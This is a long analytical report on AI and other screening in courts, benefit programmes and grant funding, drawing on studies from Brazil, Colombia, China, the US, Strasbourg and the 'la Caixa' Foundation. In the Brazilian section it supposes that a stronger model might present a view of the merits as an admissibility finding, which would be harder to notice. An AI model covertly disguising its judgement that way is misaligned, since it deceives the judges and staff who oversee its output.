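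The STF's text-generating system, MarIA, writes summaries and reports. Developers also gave it a function for drafting decisions, but Barroso chose not to release that function because he thought the matter wasn't mature enough. He and Mello still expect such use to become inevitable.

### The Superior Court of Justice: two AI tools

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) is the final court for most questions of non-constitutional federal law. It has 33 justices and, according to its *Relatório do Presidente* (2026), received 508,666 cases in 2025.

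The lower court usually decides first whether an appeal to the STJ is admissible. If it rejects the appeal, the appellant can appeal that decision but must answer each of the lower court's reasons. A unit attached to the STJ's presidency, the ARP, screens incoming cases and tries to stop inadmissible ones before they reach the justices' chambers.

The STJ has built an AI tool for this check. According to the law firm BMA, which quotes the STJ's technology plan for 2023–2024, the tool is meant to predict the lower court's grounds for refusal and whether the new appeal rebuts them. The STJ finished deploying it in June 2026.

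This test requires interpretation and is quite demanding. Suppose the lower court refused an appeal because it would require re-examining the evidence, which the STJ doesn't do. The appellant replies that nobody disputes the facts and that only their legal classification is at issue. The AI may easily find a paragraph that responds to the refusal. It is harder to judge whether the paragraph answers it, and a reader who finds the argument weak may be tempted to say that it answers nothing. The STJ's account of the finished tool mentions new resources for speeding up the flow of cases, but gives no error rate.

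STJ Logos, which the STJ launched in February 2025, is a separate and much broader system. It uses a large language model to organise a case file into its main documents. Staff can ask it questions about the case and have it summarise documents, highlight passages that bear on admissibility, and help draft the decision. Each justice's chamber can write its own instructions for the system and share them with other chambers. Logos therefore goes well beyond procedural checks, since it can help with the merits of an appeal as well as its admissibility.

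Staff used the main features of Logos to draft 261,117 decisions between February 2025 and June 2026. The STJ also found that chambers using Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024, before Logos was introduced.

It is hard to say how much of this rise Logos caused. Between the two periods, the STJ called in 350 temporary judges, who produced over 220,000 drafts of decisions and votes. It also appointed 214 new staff, most of them to the chambers. The comparison also covers only chambers that used Logos heavily, which may already have differed from the others. The court as a whole decided about 12% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, according to the STJ's *Relatório de Gestão do Exercício de 2025* (2026). In any case, a count of decisions can't show whether Logos changed who won.

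#### Do the rejections hold up?

The STJ publishes one figure on the quality of its screening. The ARP has stopped more than 250,000 cases since August 2024, and the STJ reports that its panels of justices upheld 98.47% of the ARP's rejections up to March 2026. This figure covers all of the unit's work, most of which came before the new AI tool was complete, so it is only weak evidence about AI. It would still be reassuring if it meant that justices had looked at the rejections and agreed with nearly all of them.

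It's not clear that the figure means this. The previous edition, the STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2025), reported more than 120,000 stopped cases and 95.44% of rejections upheld. If both percentages applied to all rejections since August 2024, the panels would have overturned about 5,500 by December 2025 but fewer than 4,000 by March 2026. A running total can't fall, so the STJ must have changed either what it counted or the period it covered. The percentage may also cover only challenged rejections, and the STJ says that very few people challenge a rejection. Either way, the percentage doesn't count a wrongful rejection as an error if the appellant gives up.

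There is also little research on the results. Magami Junior (2025), in *A inteligência artificial e critérios para o controle jurisdicional*, noted that both courts already used AI on the admissibility of appeals, but that no information existed to assess whether the tools solved the problems they were meant to solve. The business school and research institute FGV (2025) has surveyed the courts about the status and results of their AI tools, but the courts' own reports can't replace a comparison of outcomes with and without the tools. No published study seems to have made that comparison for VICTOR, Logos or the STJ's admissibility tool.

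#### An AI that strayed into the merits

One experiment tested whether a language model could separate admissibility from the merits. A research group at the University of Brasília, made up mostly of staff from the STF and other high courts, used real appeals against lower courts' refusals to send cases to the STF. GPT-4o mini answered fixed questions about each document, including questions on admissibility. OpenAI's o1 model then used the answers to write a legal text, which the researchers compared with the STF's actual decision.

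Gonçalves (2026), in *Modelos de linguagem generativa e a prática decisória no STF*, summarises his colleague Victor Porto's results for 15 of these appeals. The AI wrongly went into the merits in 11 of them and made something up in 12. Only one draft fully matched the STF's conclusion. In three cases the AI uncritically repeated the lower court's decision. The group initially thought that AI might take over much of the work of judges' assistants, but abandoned that idea.

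The sample is small and the models are old, so the error rates are probably a poor guide to how current systems would perform. The kind of error is more interesting. The STF should decide only whether it may hear these appeals, but the files are full of arguments about who is right, and a model that reads a whole file can easily respond to those arguments. A better model might make this mistake less often. It might also learn to present a view of the merits as a finding on admissibility, which would be harder to notice. The experiment doesn't test that possibility.

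### Influence without a decision

Oscar Valente Cardoso, a Brazilian federal judge, argues in *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) that AI support tools change how judges reason even when every decision remains formally human. He therefore thinks the usual question of whether AI is deciding cases misses much of its effect. A tool that suggests precedents affects which ones the judge considers, and one that offers a standard text makes it easier to treat the case as a standard one. The judge may then fit the case to the text instead of first checking whether the text fits the case.

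An appellant can attack the reasons a judge gives, but can't easily challenge a ranking of precedents that the judge saw on a screen, because the decision doesn't reveal it. Cardoso calls this indirect opacity. He points out that the rules of Brazil's National Council of Justice require human supervision and traceability, but he thinks a judge could meet the supervision requirement by skimming a generated text and approving it. In his view, a judge who signs a decision is its author only if they have worked through the reasons and can reconstruct them.

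Cardoso's argument is legal, and he offers no measurements. Judges already relied on precedent databases, templates and assistants' drafts, so some of the influence he describes predates AI. Measuring what AI adds would require comparing it with the assistants who used to suggest precedents. Still, his argument is a problem for premise 1, because a tool can affect the judgement of the merits without making one. For example, VICTOR could affect the decision on the teacher's pension by suggesting the wrong precedent to the person who decides.

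Cardoso would let courts use AI to organise files and find precedents, provided that judges explain in their own reasons why a suggested precedent applies. In the teacher's case, someone would have to write down why the pension theme covers her, and she could then dispute that reasoning.

### Choosing cases in Colombia

Colombia's Constitutional Court has a different kind of screening stage, in which it chooses which *tutela* judgments to review. A tutela is a fast procedure that anyone in Colombia can use to ask a judge to protect a fundamental right, for example by ordering a health insurer to pay for treatment. Every tutela judgment eventually goes to the Court. People file more than 600,000 tutelas a year, and the Court reviews only a tiny fraction of the judgments and lets the rest stand.

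The law lets two justices choose the cases "without express reasons and according to their own judgement". The Court has published criteria to guide them, such as whether a case raises a new question or someone urgently needs protection. Applying these criteria is hardly mechanical and comes close to deciding whether the lower judge got an important case wrong.

Staff and law students have traditionally read the incoming judgments and summarised the promising ones for the justices. The Court tried an Argentine system, Prometea, on health cases, and its promoters said it could find the urgent ones in minutes instead of months. In 2020 the Court announced its own version, PretorIA. Víctor Saavedra and Juan Carlos Upegui studied the project in 2021 for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. They describe a system that searches judgments, labels them by categories the Court has chosen,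 and produces statistics. For example, it might flag that a case involves a child or a pregnant woman. The justices still choose the cases.

The speed claim comes from the Prometea trial and is not a result for PretorIA. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the cases the Court selected using PretorIA and those it would have selected without it.

The labels could matter, though. If PretorIA doesn't label a patient as pregnant, her case may look like thousands of other disputes with insurers, and a justice who searches for pregnant patients won't find it. But nobody can read 600,000 judgments closely, so staff must already miss many urgent cases. PretorIA could find some of those, which would be a welcome influence. A few officials, including the national ombudsman, can ask the Court to reconsider a case it passed over, but they have to know about the case first.

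### What happened when China opened the door

None of these courts has shown what would happen if its screening became much weaker. China's reform provides some evidence, although it had nothing to do with AI.

Until May 2015, a filing division in each Chinese court reviewed cases before accepting them. Officials could look into the substance of a case, and they often turned away disputes that might cause trouble, such as complaints about home demolitions. Sometimes they gave no written refusal, which left people with nothing to appeal. A reform that month replaced this review with registration. A court now has to accept a case that meets the legal conditions on its face, usually on the spot, and give a written ruling if it refuses. If papers are missing, it has to tell the person what to add.

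The effect appeared in the first month, when courts accepted about 1.13 million cases, 29% more than in the same month of 2014, according to China's Supreme People's Court. Administrative cases, in which people sue the government, more than tripled. For 2015 as a whole, local courts accepted about 19.5 million cases, 25% more than the year before.

If the reform caused the entire 29% rise, the old filing stage had been keeping out about 22% of the cases people would otherwise have brought. For every 100 cases accepted before, there were 129 after, and 29 is 22% of 129. That 22% would include cases from people who never went to the court because they expected a refusal.

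The 22% is probably too high. Caseloads were already growing by about 10% a year, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to roughly 15%. A revised law on suing the government took effect on the same day as the reform and widened the range of official acts that people could challenge, so the jump in administrative cases had at least two causes. Some people had probably also waited to file until the new rules began.

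On the other hand, plaintiffs still had to meet conditions such as having a direct interest in the dispute and filing in a court with jurisdiction, and the rules still excluded cases that officials considered a threat to national security or unity. Lawyers reported that some courts still turned people away informally or steered them into mediation before filing. Courts could also accept a case and then dismiss it without reaching the merits. Some of the screening therefore probably moved later in the process or became less visible. The numbers also don't show how many of the additional cases succeeded.

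Even so, the number of cases courts heard changed greatly after the way they received cases changed. Formally, the old filing stage only checked whether a case could begin, but its power came from officials' freedom to look at the substance. Under premise 1, a procedural check doesn't involve that freedom.

### Could courts do without it?

Judges reply to much of this, with good reason, that a court without screening would stop working. Barroso and Mello report that Brazil had over 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024, and that a case took four years on average. The STJ's president compares its half a million new cases a year with the roughly 10,000 to 20,000 that each of France's two highest courts decides. If the justices had to study every appeal in full, people with strong cases would wait even longer, which can deny them a remedy just as a wrongful rejection can, and some would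 presumably give up.

Brazil's lawmakers have accepted this argument. In 2026 they passed a law that lets the STJ hear a special appeal, its main type of case, only if the legal question is relevant beyond the parties. Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026), in *Panorama Tribunais Superiores*, count 262,587 new cases at the STJ in the first half of that year. But deciding whether a question is relevant requires more judgement than checking for a missing signature or a late filing. The heavy caseloads that lead courts to want AI also lead them to adopt tests that are harder to apply without judgement.

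Courts need to screen cases, which is a strong reason to have a filter and perhaps to let AI help with it, but that need doesn't make premise 1 true. A court could admit that its filter involves a quick look at the merits and still defend the filter as necessary.

The other defence is that a judge signs the result. The signature makes someone answerable and gives the parties a person to appeal against, but whether the judge also made the judgement depends on how much time they had. The STJ issued 424,079 final decisions in the first half of 2026, an average of about 70 per justice per day, including weekends. In July 2025, during the court's recess, the presidency issued 7,681 decisions with the ARP's support, or about 250 a day. Nobody can reconstruct the reasoning in 250 appeals a day, so the real examination must happen among the staff, and increasingly in the software they use.

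An appellant who thinks the staff or the software made a mistake can ask the justices to review the decision. Under a 2026 rule change, the STJ's presidency will be able to decide challenges to its own ARP-supported rejections once the court has issued detailed regulations. These challenges will then no longer have to go to the other justices' chambers.

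## Benefits and filings: how formal requirements change who succeeds

Many of the courts' tests required a view on who should win, but many other checks don't. An agency can tell that a woman missed her food assistance interview, or that her renewal form never arrived, without deciding whether she deserves the assistance. Premise 1 is true of checks like these, so more depends on premise 2, that anyone who fails a formal requirement either had no good claim or can fix the problem.

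The best evidence on how formal requirements change who succeeds comes from American benefit programmes. Most of it concerns reporting rules, office closures and call centres, not AI. It still bears on premise 2, which is about the requirements themselves, whoever checks them. But a rule's effect counts towards AI's influence only if the AI changed how the rule worked in practice.

### How a qualified person fails

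Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the difficulties people face in dealing with a public programme. These include learning the rules, collecting documents, getting to appointments, and the stress or shame that can come with these tasks.

Suppose a cleaner with three employers applies for food assistance, and her income is well below the limit. To prove it, she needs pay slips from all three, but one pays her in cash, and the letter listing the documents went to her old address. Someone with the same income and a single employer could upload one pay slip and finish in ten minutes. The check is supposed to measure income, but it also measures how tidy people's records are and whether they have help.

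The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser suggested in 1982 that such hassle is useful because it puts off the people who need a benefit least, who have better things to do with their time. If so, a formal requirement would weed out weak claims before anyone had to look at them. The argument works best when the hassle is waiting in a queue, but a form that is hard to understand may put off people who read poorly or are ill, and they often need the benefit most.

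### Fewer offices, fewer successful claims

The US Social Security Administration runs local offices that help people apply for disability benefits. Staff check the non-medical conditions, such as work history or income, and pass the file to a state examiner, who decides whether the applicant is disabled. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the agency closed 118 of these offices. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs at least two years later. The medical standard and the examiners who applied it stayed the same.

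Applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. In an average postal area, that meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter. So nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about 55% of applications in the comparison areas. (This assumes that the closures didn't also weaken the applications people still made, for instance because they filled in the forms without help.)

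Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates. They fell by only 3% among people with the most severe conditions, but by 34% among those whom examiners typically refuse at first and approve on appeal.

The extra trouble was fairly small. Waiting times at neighbouring offices rose by about five minutes, and the drive to the nearest open office took about ten minutes longer. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the neighbouring offices, only 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices.

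Whether the closures did harm depends partly on who deserves the benefit. By the government's own standard, the closures' social costs were more than five times their benefits. Deshpande and Li find that the closures were a net gain if only the most severely disabled people count as deserving.

They also discuss two experiments that point the other way. In Indonesia, making households apply in person for a welfare programme mostly kept out richer ones. In the United States, help with applying for food assistance brought in people who were healthier than existing recipients and received smaller benefits. Hassle can therefore screen out people with less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted. This does not support premise 2, though, because a requirement that improves targeting still changes who succeeds.

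When the Social Security Administration withdrew human help, some people could no longer manage the existing requirements. None of this effect came from AI or a new rule.

### An interview at the end of the month

The cleanest test of premise 2 comes from San Francisco. People on SNAP, the main American food assistance programme, have to renew periodically by filling in a form, sending proof of income, and talking to a caseworker. This interview is meant to help people with the paperwork, and the caseworker doesn't determine eligibility in it, but federal rules require it at least once a year.

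The city spread first interviews over the month to even out its caseworkers' workload. Staff went down a list of cases and gave each one the next available date, so the date was effectively random. But everyone had to finish by the last day of the month, so someone with an interview on the 2nd had four weeks to rebook if she missed it, while someone with an interview on the 26th had a few days.

In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2020) examined about 40,000 benefit renewals and found that people with interviews at the end of the month were 10 percentage points less likely to renew than those with interviews at the start, a drop of 22%. This gap would not exist if only ineligible people failed to renew. The households that lost benefits because of a late interview were about as needy as the average household on the programme. People missed late interviews no more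 often than early ones, but they had less time to reschedule.

A defender of premise 2 can point out that most of these mistakes were corrected. Three quarters of the households that dropped out because of a late interview were back within weeks. Leaving and soon returning is common elsewhere too. *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) cites an estimate that 17–28% of SNAP households in selected states left and returned within four months during a given year. But the city didn't pay benefits for the time households were off the programme, and even a week without them could cost a family of four up to $150. The quarter of households that didn't return within weeks stayed off for at least a year, which could cost up to about $2,000 per person.

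Institutions readily hand tasks like scheduling to software. Nobody in San Francisco meant the dates to affect who got food assistance, but they did, and they would have had the same effect if a program, rather than staff, had assigned them from the same list.

### Arkansas: people who met the rule but didn't report it

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first state to impose a work requirement on some people in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Enrollees aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month working, training or volunteering, unless they qualified for an exemption, such as for a disability. The state told them to report online each month and removed those who failed to comply or report for three months in a year. About 18,000 adults had lost coverage by the time a federal judge stopped the scheme in early 2019, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements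 In Arkansas* (2020).

Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states. They compared the change in coverage among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with the change among Arkansans of other ages, then compared that difference with the same difference in the other states. This removes trends that affected everyone in Arkansas or everyone in that age group.

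Nearly 97% of the Arkansans in the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt before it took effect. Yet coverage through Medicaid or the subsidised insurance market fell by about 13 percentage points relative to the comparison groups, and employment didn't rise noticeably. The coverage estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 23 points, and only 14% of the people contacted completed the survey. If the true loss was at the bottom of that range, people who didn't meet the requirement could account for all of it, but if it was anywhere near the middle, most of the people who lost coverage must have qualified for it.

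The survey also suggests why. A third of the people in the target group with this kind of coverage had heard nothing about the policy. Of those whom the state had told to report, only about half did so regularly. Many of the others lacked internet access. The most common reason for not reporting regularly, which 22 people gave, was that they thought they didn't meet the requirement, but their other answers suggest that all 22 did.

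These losses came from the reporting rule and the choice to collect reports online, so a perfectly accurate system would have recorded the same missing reports. This is the strongest evidence against premise 2, but it is not evidence against AI.

### Indiana's automated welfare office

Automation played a much larger part in Indiana. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF, a small cash programme for poor families. Applicants would use a website or call centre instead of dealing with a caseworker who knew them. The state kept the final decisions on eligibility, so the formal division of labour was much like the one institutions now propose for AI.

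Between October 2007 and May 2008, the new automated system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, but it performed so badly that the state stopped the expansion. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared these counties with most of those the system never reached. A year after automation, enrolment in the automated counties was 15% lower for SNAP, 24% lower for TANF and 4% lower for Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. The programmes' rules applied statewide, so they can't explain the gap between counties.

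Applicants sent in documents, which had to be scanned again even if the old office already held paper copies. The system often lost these documents, nearly 283,000 of them by early 2009, and a single missing document was enough for a denial. Staff tended to treat a mistake as the applicant's fault and as a refusal to cooperate, and the notice didn't explain what the mistake was. Applicants who called to ask generally got a different operator each time, if anyone answered. Call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denials to improve their timeliness figures.

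In *Caseworkers vs Computers*, Eubanks (2013) describes a nun who missed an interview because she was playing the church organ that day. She had tried repeatedly to reschedule it, but her case was closed for "failure to cooperate".

The phrase "failure to cooperate" turned a missed step into a finding about the applicant. According to Midpage's summary of *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), a class action over the system, Indiana's notices gave codes such as this one without individual details. The state's Supreme Court held that these notices explained too little to satisfy due process. But it also held that the state could deny food assistance to someone who failed to cooperate in establishing eligibility. The state could therefore keep using the category, as long as it told people what they had done wrong.

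Automation reduced new enrolment by similar amounts in all three programmes, but it increased departures most in TANF. This pattern fits the mechanism, because TANF recipients had more chances to fail a check. They had to renew every six months and report every change of income, whereas Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year.

Wu and Meyer also found that the new applicants the system screened out were less needy than average, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would expect, but the existing recipients it screened out were needier. Four years after Indiana abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower.

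How much of this the software caused is harder to say, because Indiana replaced local caseworkers, hired a contractor, moved people to call centres and digitised its records all at once, and the study measures the combined effect. None of it was AI in today's sense. A modern language model could probably have read most of those lost documents within days, but it wouldn't have helped the nun, whose problem was how the office responded when a step was missing.

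### Medicaid after 2023

Something similar happened later on a national scale. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra Medicaid money on condition that they didn't remove people from the programme. When that condition ended in March 2023, states had to check everyone's eligibility again. By September 2024 they had removed about 25 million people, according to KFF, an American health policy research group. About 69% of the removals were procedural, meaning that the state hadn't found the person ineligible but had removed them for another reason, typically not returning a form.

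That figure includes some people who had a new job with insurance and ignored the letter, so it is not a rate of wrongful rejection. Before the checks began, the federal health department projected that about 15 million people would lose coverage, including 6.8 million who would still be eligible. In a KFF survey of people who had lost Medicaid, a little under half said they were back on it by early 2024, and nearly a quarter had no insurance. As in San Francisco, many people corrected the problem, but a substantial minority didn't.

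Most procedural removals resulted from the renewal requirement and the way states contacted people, but faulty automation caused a smaller number. In 2023 federal officials found that 30 states (counting the District of Columbia) had programmed their systems to check the eligibility of whole households instead of each person. A child can qualify at a higher family income than a parent. When records didn't show that the parent still qualified, some systems sent the family a form and, if nobody returned it, removed both the parent and the child. The states had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people, many of them children. This was an ordinary programming error that didn't involve AI, and applied correctly, the rule would have kept those children covered.

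### Renewal without a form

The system with that error was meant to make renewal easier. Federal rules require states to look first at the records they already have, such as wage data or a recent food assistance decision. If the records show that someone still qualifies, the state renews her coverage without any action from her. She gets a form only when the records are inconclusive.

Defenders of automation can reasonably reply that if formal requirements exclude people because of the paperwork, software that does the paperwork should let more of them succeed. According to KFF, more than 30 million people, about 61% of those who kept their Medicaid in the checks after 2023, were renewed automatically. Many of them would have returned the form and kept their coverage anyway, but with automatic renewal none could lose it over a missing pay slip or an old address.

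Automatic renewal is also a form of one-way screening, because the record check can renew someone's coverage but can't end it. People can lose coverage at the next step. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 44 states the system automatically closes a case around the renewal date if it has no renewal information, which may happen even when the person's form is unread in an inbox. To prevent that, 38 states now flag renewal documents from any source as soon as they arrive, up from 33 in 2025.

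### What AI will do in the 2027 work requirements

A 2025 law will soon provide the next large test by extending work requirements like Arkansas's to most of the country. The requirements apply to the about 20 million people who have Medicaid through the expansions that most states adopted, though many will be exempt. States must confirm that the rest are working, studying or volunteering when they apply and at least every six months afterwards. Many will therefore have to renew twice as often as before, and Indiana's experience suggests that this alone will cause some of them to lose coverage.

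The Medicaid work requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the Trump administration offered states a grace period. States that use it must still check whether people comply, but need not deny or end anyone's coverage for noncompliance before July 2027 (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). By late November, about a dozen states had said they would use the grace period. Iowa had decided not to, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

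Much will depend on each state's rules. For the first year of the new Medicaid rules, federal regulations let states take a person's word that she is too ill to work. At least six states will demand documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). A person without insurance may not be able to afford a doctor to sign them.

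Conventional software will matter too. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a Michigan woman whom the state wrongly denied coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. She had managed a bank and was good with computers, but it took her months to get the decision reversed, and she wanted to give up several times. Deloitte, the consultancy that runs the system, told KFF Health News that it had found no anomalies causing routine denials to disabled people. Sixteen states plan to have Deloitte adapt their systems for the work requirements.

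AI has a much smaller role so far. In a survey of state officials, Brooks and colleagues found that 15 states used it in some part of eligibility and enrolment in early 2026, most often to help staff look up policies. Five states used it to extract details such as income from uploaded documents, and one used it to match data. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) lists six states that plan to use AI for the work requirements: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Another 21 hadn't decided.

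| Planned use of AI for work requirements | States |
|---|---|
| Processing documents | 5 |
| Matching data from different sources | 5 |
| Supporting eligibility staff | 4 |
| Other automation behind the scenes | 3 |
| Dealing directly with enrollees | 3 |
| Searching medical claims for signs of an exemption | 2 |

New Mexico restricts AI in the usual way. The state will use it to help verify pay stubs, volunteers' timesheets and college class schedules, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*. Hoodline's *Sooner State Bets on Bots to Police Medicaid Work Rules* (2026) reports that New Mexico officials stress that "AI is not making decisions".

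These are plans, and it is too early to know how the AI will affect anyone's coverage, but earlier evidence gives some idea of what to look for. Officials in eight states told Tolbert and colleagues that data matching might confirm the status of 60–80% of current enrollees subject to the requirement. The rest will have to submit information themselves.

An invented example combines this with the figures from Arkansas. Out of 1,000 people subject to the requirement, 970 qualify for coverage because they meet it or should be exempt. If everyone has to report and half fail to, 485 qualified people lose coverage. If data matching automatically confirms 700 of the qualified people, only 270 have to report. If half of those fail to, 135 lose coverage, which is 350 fewer than without the matching.

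The example is probably too optimistic about the last 270. The databases miss people such as gig workers, homeless people and those whose illness hasn't yet produced any medical claims, and they may find it harder than average to prove their status. Still, automation would help a great deal, and a state that refused to use it in order to limit the influence of machines would leave its residents worse off.

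But changing 350 outcomes out of 1,000 is a very large influence for software that only checks paperwork, even if nearly all the changes are for the better. Premise 2 fails here too, because how a state checks a formal requirement largely determines who keeps their insurance.

The same sensitivity makes errors serious. If an AI reads an 80 on a timesheet as a 60 and the caseworker doesn't notice, the enrollee gets a letter asking for more proof. In principle she can easily correct the mistake, but she has to respond on time to an official request, which half the people in Arkansas didn't manage to do. States won't learn much about such errors from the AI's accuracy on documents alone. They would also need to know how many of the people it wrongly flagged ended up without coverage.

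The drop in food assistance is an early warning of how quickly new requirements can cause problems. The 2025 law also tightened SNAP's work requirement, and participation fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to the state's difficulty in applying the new rules. Some of the people who left presumably no longer qualified, and the totals don't separate them from those who did. There is no sign that AI caused the drop.

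### When a court filing has a defect

In court, whether someone can correct a formal mistake depends on whether the deadline keeps running in the meantime. Two courts have settled this question in opposite ways.

The European Court of Human Rights has the stricter rule. Under Rule 47 of its Rules of Court, applicants must complete every relevant part of the official form, sign it, and attach copies of the decisions they are complaining about. If something is missing, the Court normally won't examine the application. They may send a new one, but only a complete application stops the four-month time limit, unless the Court accepts an earlier date.

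A man who says the police beat him during his arrest might post his form a week before the four-month deadline but forget to enclose his national court's final judgment. By the time the registry writes to him, the deadline has passed. He can correct the mistake within a day and still lose the case, however badly the police treated him.

Until 2014, a letter outlining the complaint was usually enough to stop the time limit from running. The Court tightened the rule because incomplete applications took up so much of the registry's time. In the first year, more than a fifth of new applications failed to comply. The stricter rule is partly defensible, since four months is long enough for most people to fill in a form, and there are exceptions for urgent requests and for applicants who adequately explain the omission. But a prisoner without a lawyer will find the form harder than a law firm does,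 and the exceptions depend on his knowing to explain the omission.

In American federal courts, Rule 5(d)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure forbids a clerk to refuse a paper solely because it isn't in the required form. The rule dates from 1991, when some local courts were telling clerks to turn such papers away. The drafting committee objected that this practice "exposes litigants to the hazards of time bars" and said that enforcing rules of form is a job for a judge. A clerk may still tell the litigant about the defect or report it to the judge.

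A defective complaint that arrives on the last day counts as filed that day. The judge can order the litigant to fix it, and can reject it if the litigant doesn't. In *Becker v. Montgomery* (2001), the US Supreme Court treated a missing signature the same way. An Ohio prisoner had typed his name on a notice of appeal but hadn't signed it, and the appeals court dismissed his appeal after the deadline had passed. The Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it because he could supply the signature late.

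Both courts require much the same things of a filing, and neither wrote its rule with AI in mind. But if both gave the check to the same AI, and it mistook a faint signature for a blank space, the American litigant would get a notice and a chance to reply, while the Strasbourg applicant could lose his case unless someone in the registry looked at the form again.

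## Grants: what AI pre-screening removes and whether reviewers restore it

The Strasbourg applicant with the faint signature needed someone in the registry to look at his form again. Premise 3 is that people do look again, and that they notice and undo wrongful rejections. The most useful evidence comes from research funding, because one funder ran an AI filter alongside its ordinary review before relying on it. This let the funder see how the proposals the AI would have removed fared in ordinary review.

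### The "la Caixa" Foundation's filter

The funder is the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity based in Barcelona. Its main health programme gives biomedical researchers in Spain and Portugal up to €500,000, or up to €1 million for a consortium. The programme gets 500–700 applications a year and funds about one in twenty. Staff first check that applications are eligible. About 200 outside experts then review them remotely and score them from 1 to 8, and the best 80 or so go on to interviews.

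The foundation put an AI filter before the remote review to save the experts' time. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe how it works. (They work for the foundation and its contractors.)

1. Three language models, all much smaller than a modern chatbot, read the full text of the proposal. The foundation has trained them on its past proposals and the scores that experts gave them.
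2. Each model predicts whether the proposal belongs in the bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class meant a score below 5.54.
3. The system flags the proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.
4. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to the experts as usual.

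The foundation trialled the filter in 2022 without letting it affect any application, then began using it in 2023. The figures for 2025 come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by AI | Rescued by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (on paper only) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

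Reviewers restored 26% of the flagged proposals in the trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. This seems to support premise 3, since reviewers who overrule the AI about a third of the time are not just approving whatever it suggests.

### Did they rescue the right ones?

In the trial, every proposal also went through the ordinary process, so the foundation could check how the rescued ones fared. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached an interview. In 2023, one of the 35 rescued proposals did, but it didn't win a grant. So the 65 rescues in those two rounds didn't change who got funded.

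The reviewers in the trial missed the only wrongful rejection. Both confirmed the removal of a flagged proposal that won a grant in the ordinary process.

They made the same mistake on a proposal that the AI hadn't flagged. The foundation had mixed 13 unflagged proposals with the flagged ones and told the reviewers that some were unflagged. Both reviewers discarded the same unflagged proposal, which also went on to win a grant. In the live system they would not have discarded it, because reviewers see only what the AI flags. But the case suggests that a quick look can miss a fundable project even when the AI hasn't flagged it.

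The results suggest that few good proposals needed rescuing, because the filter was cautious and fairly good at finding weak ones. This explanation fits the numbers better than the view of Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who think the results highlight how important reviewers are for rescuing wrongly flagged proposals. At the programme's usual success rate, the foundation would have funded roughly 30 projects in 2022. If the AI had flagged 116 proposals at random, it would have flagged about six of those 30, but it flagged only one. The AI also flagged a proposal only when all three models put it in the bottom class. If one model had been enough, it would have flagged 216 proposals, nearly twice as many.

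The filter would have had very little influence in the trial. One project would have lost its grant and another would presumably have received the money, so two of 546 outcomes would have changed, or about 0.4%. That swap is minor compared with the noise in the rest of the process. In 2020, proposals moved by an average of almost four places out of twelve between the remote review and the interviews.

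However, this estimate depends on a single lost project, and one loss in one round is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from almost none to about five per round. The foundation can't simply repeat the count for the live rounds, because the proposals it removes never get expert scores.

Rescue also takes up some of the time that the filter saves. In 2025, two people each did a quick read of the 122 flagged proposals, for a total of 244 reads. 76 proposals then skipped expert review, which saved 228–304 full reviews if each would have gone to three or four experts, as the foundation's 2026 rules specify. A full review takes much longer than a quick read, so the foundation still saves time overall. But many of the reviewers in the trial doubted that the process was worth it, and some suggested a lottery among the eligible proposals instead. The foundation rejected the idea because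 about 30% of the proposals that reach the experts are still "immature", and a lottery might fund some of them.

### "Unlikely to be funded" is not a procedural test

The filter estimates merit, although the foundation treats it as an improvement to its eligibility screening. It predicts the experts' scores, which cover the quality of the project, its methods, its potential impact and the team's abilities. In this respect it is much more like the Strasbourg court's "manifestly ill-founded" test than a check for a missing signature, so premise 1 fails here as well.

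The difference matters to applicants. Someone who forgot a signature can look up the rule she broke and sign the form if the funder lets her, but a researcher whose proposal looks unlikely to succeed hasn't broken any rule. When the reviewers asked the foundation what criteria the AI used, it said the AI had none and only picked up statistical similarities to past proposals.

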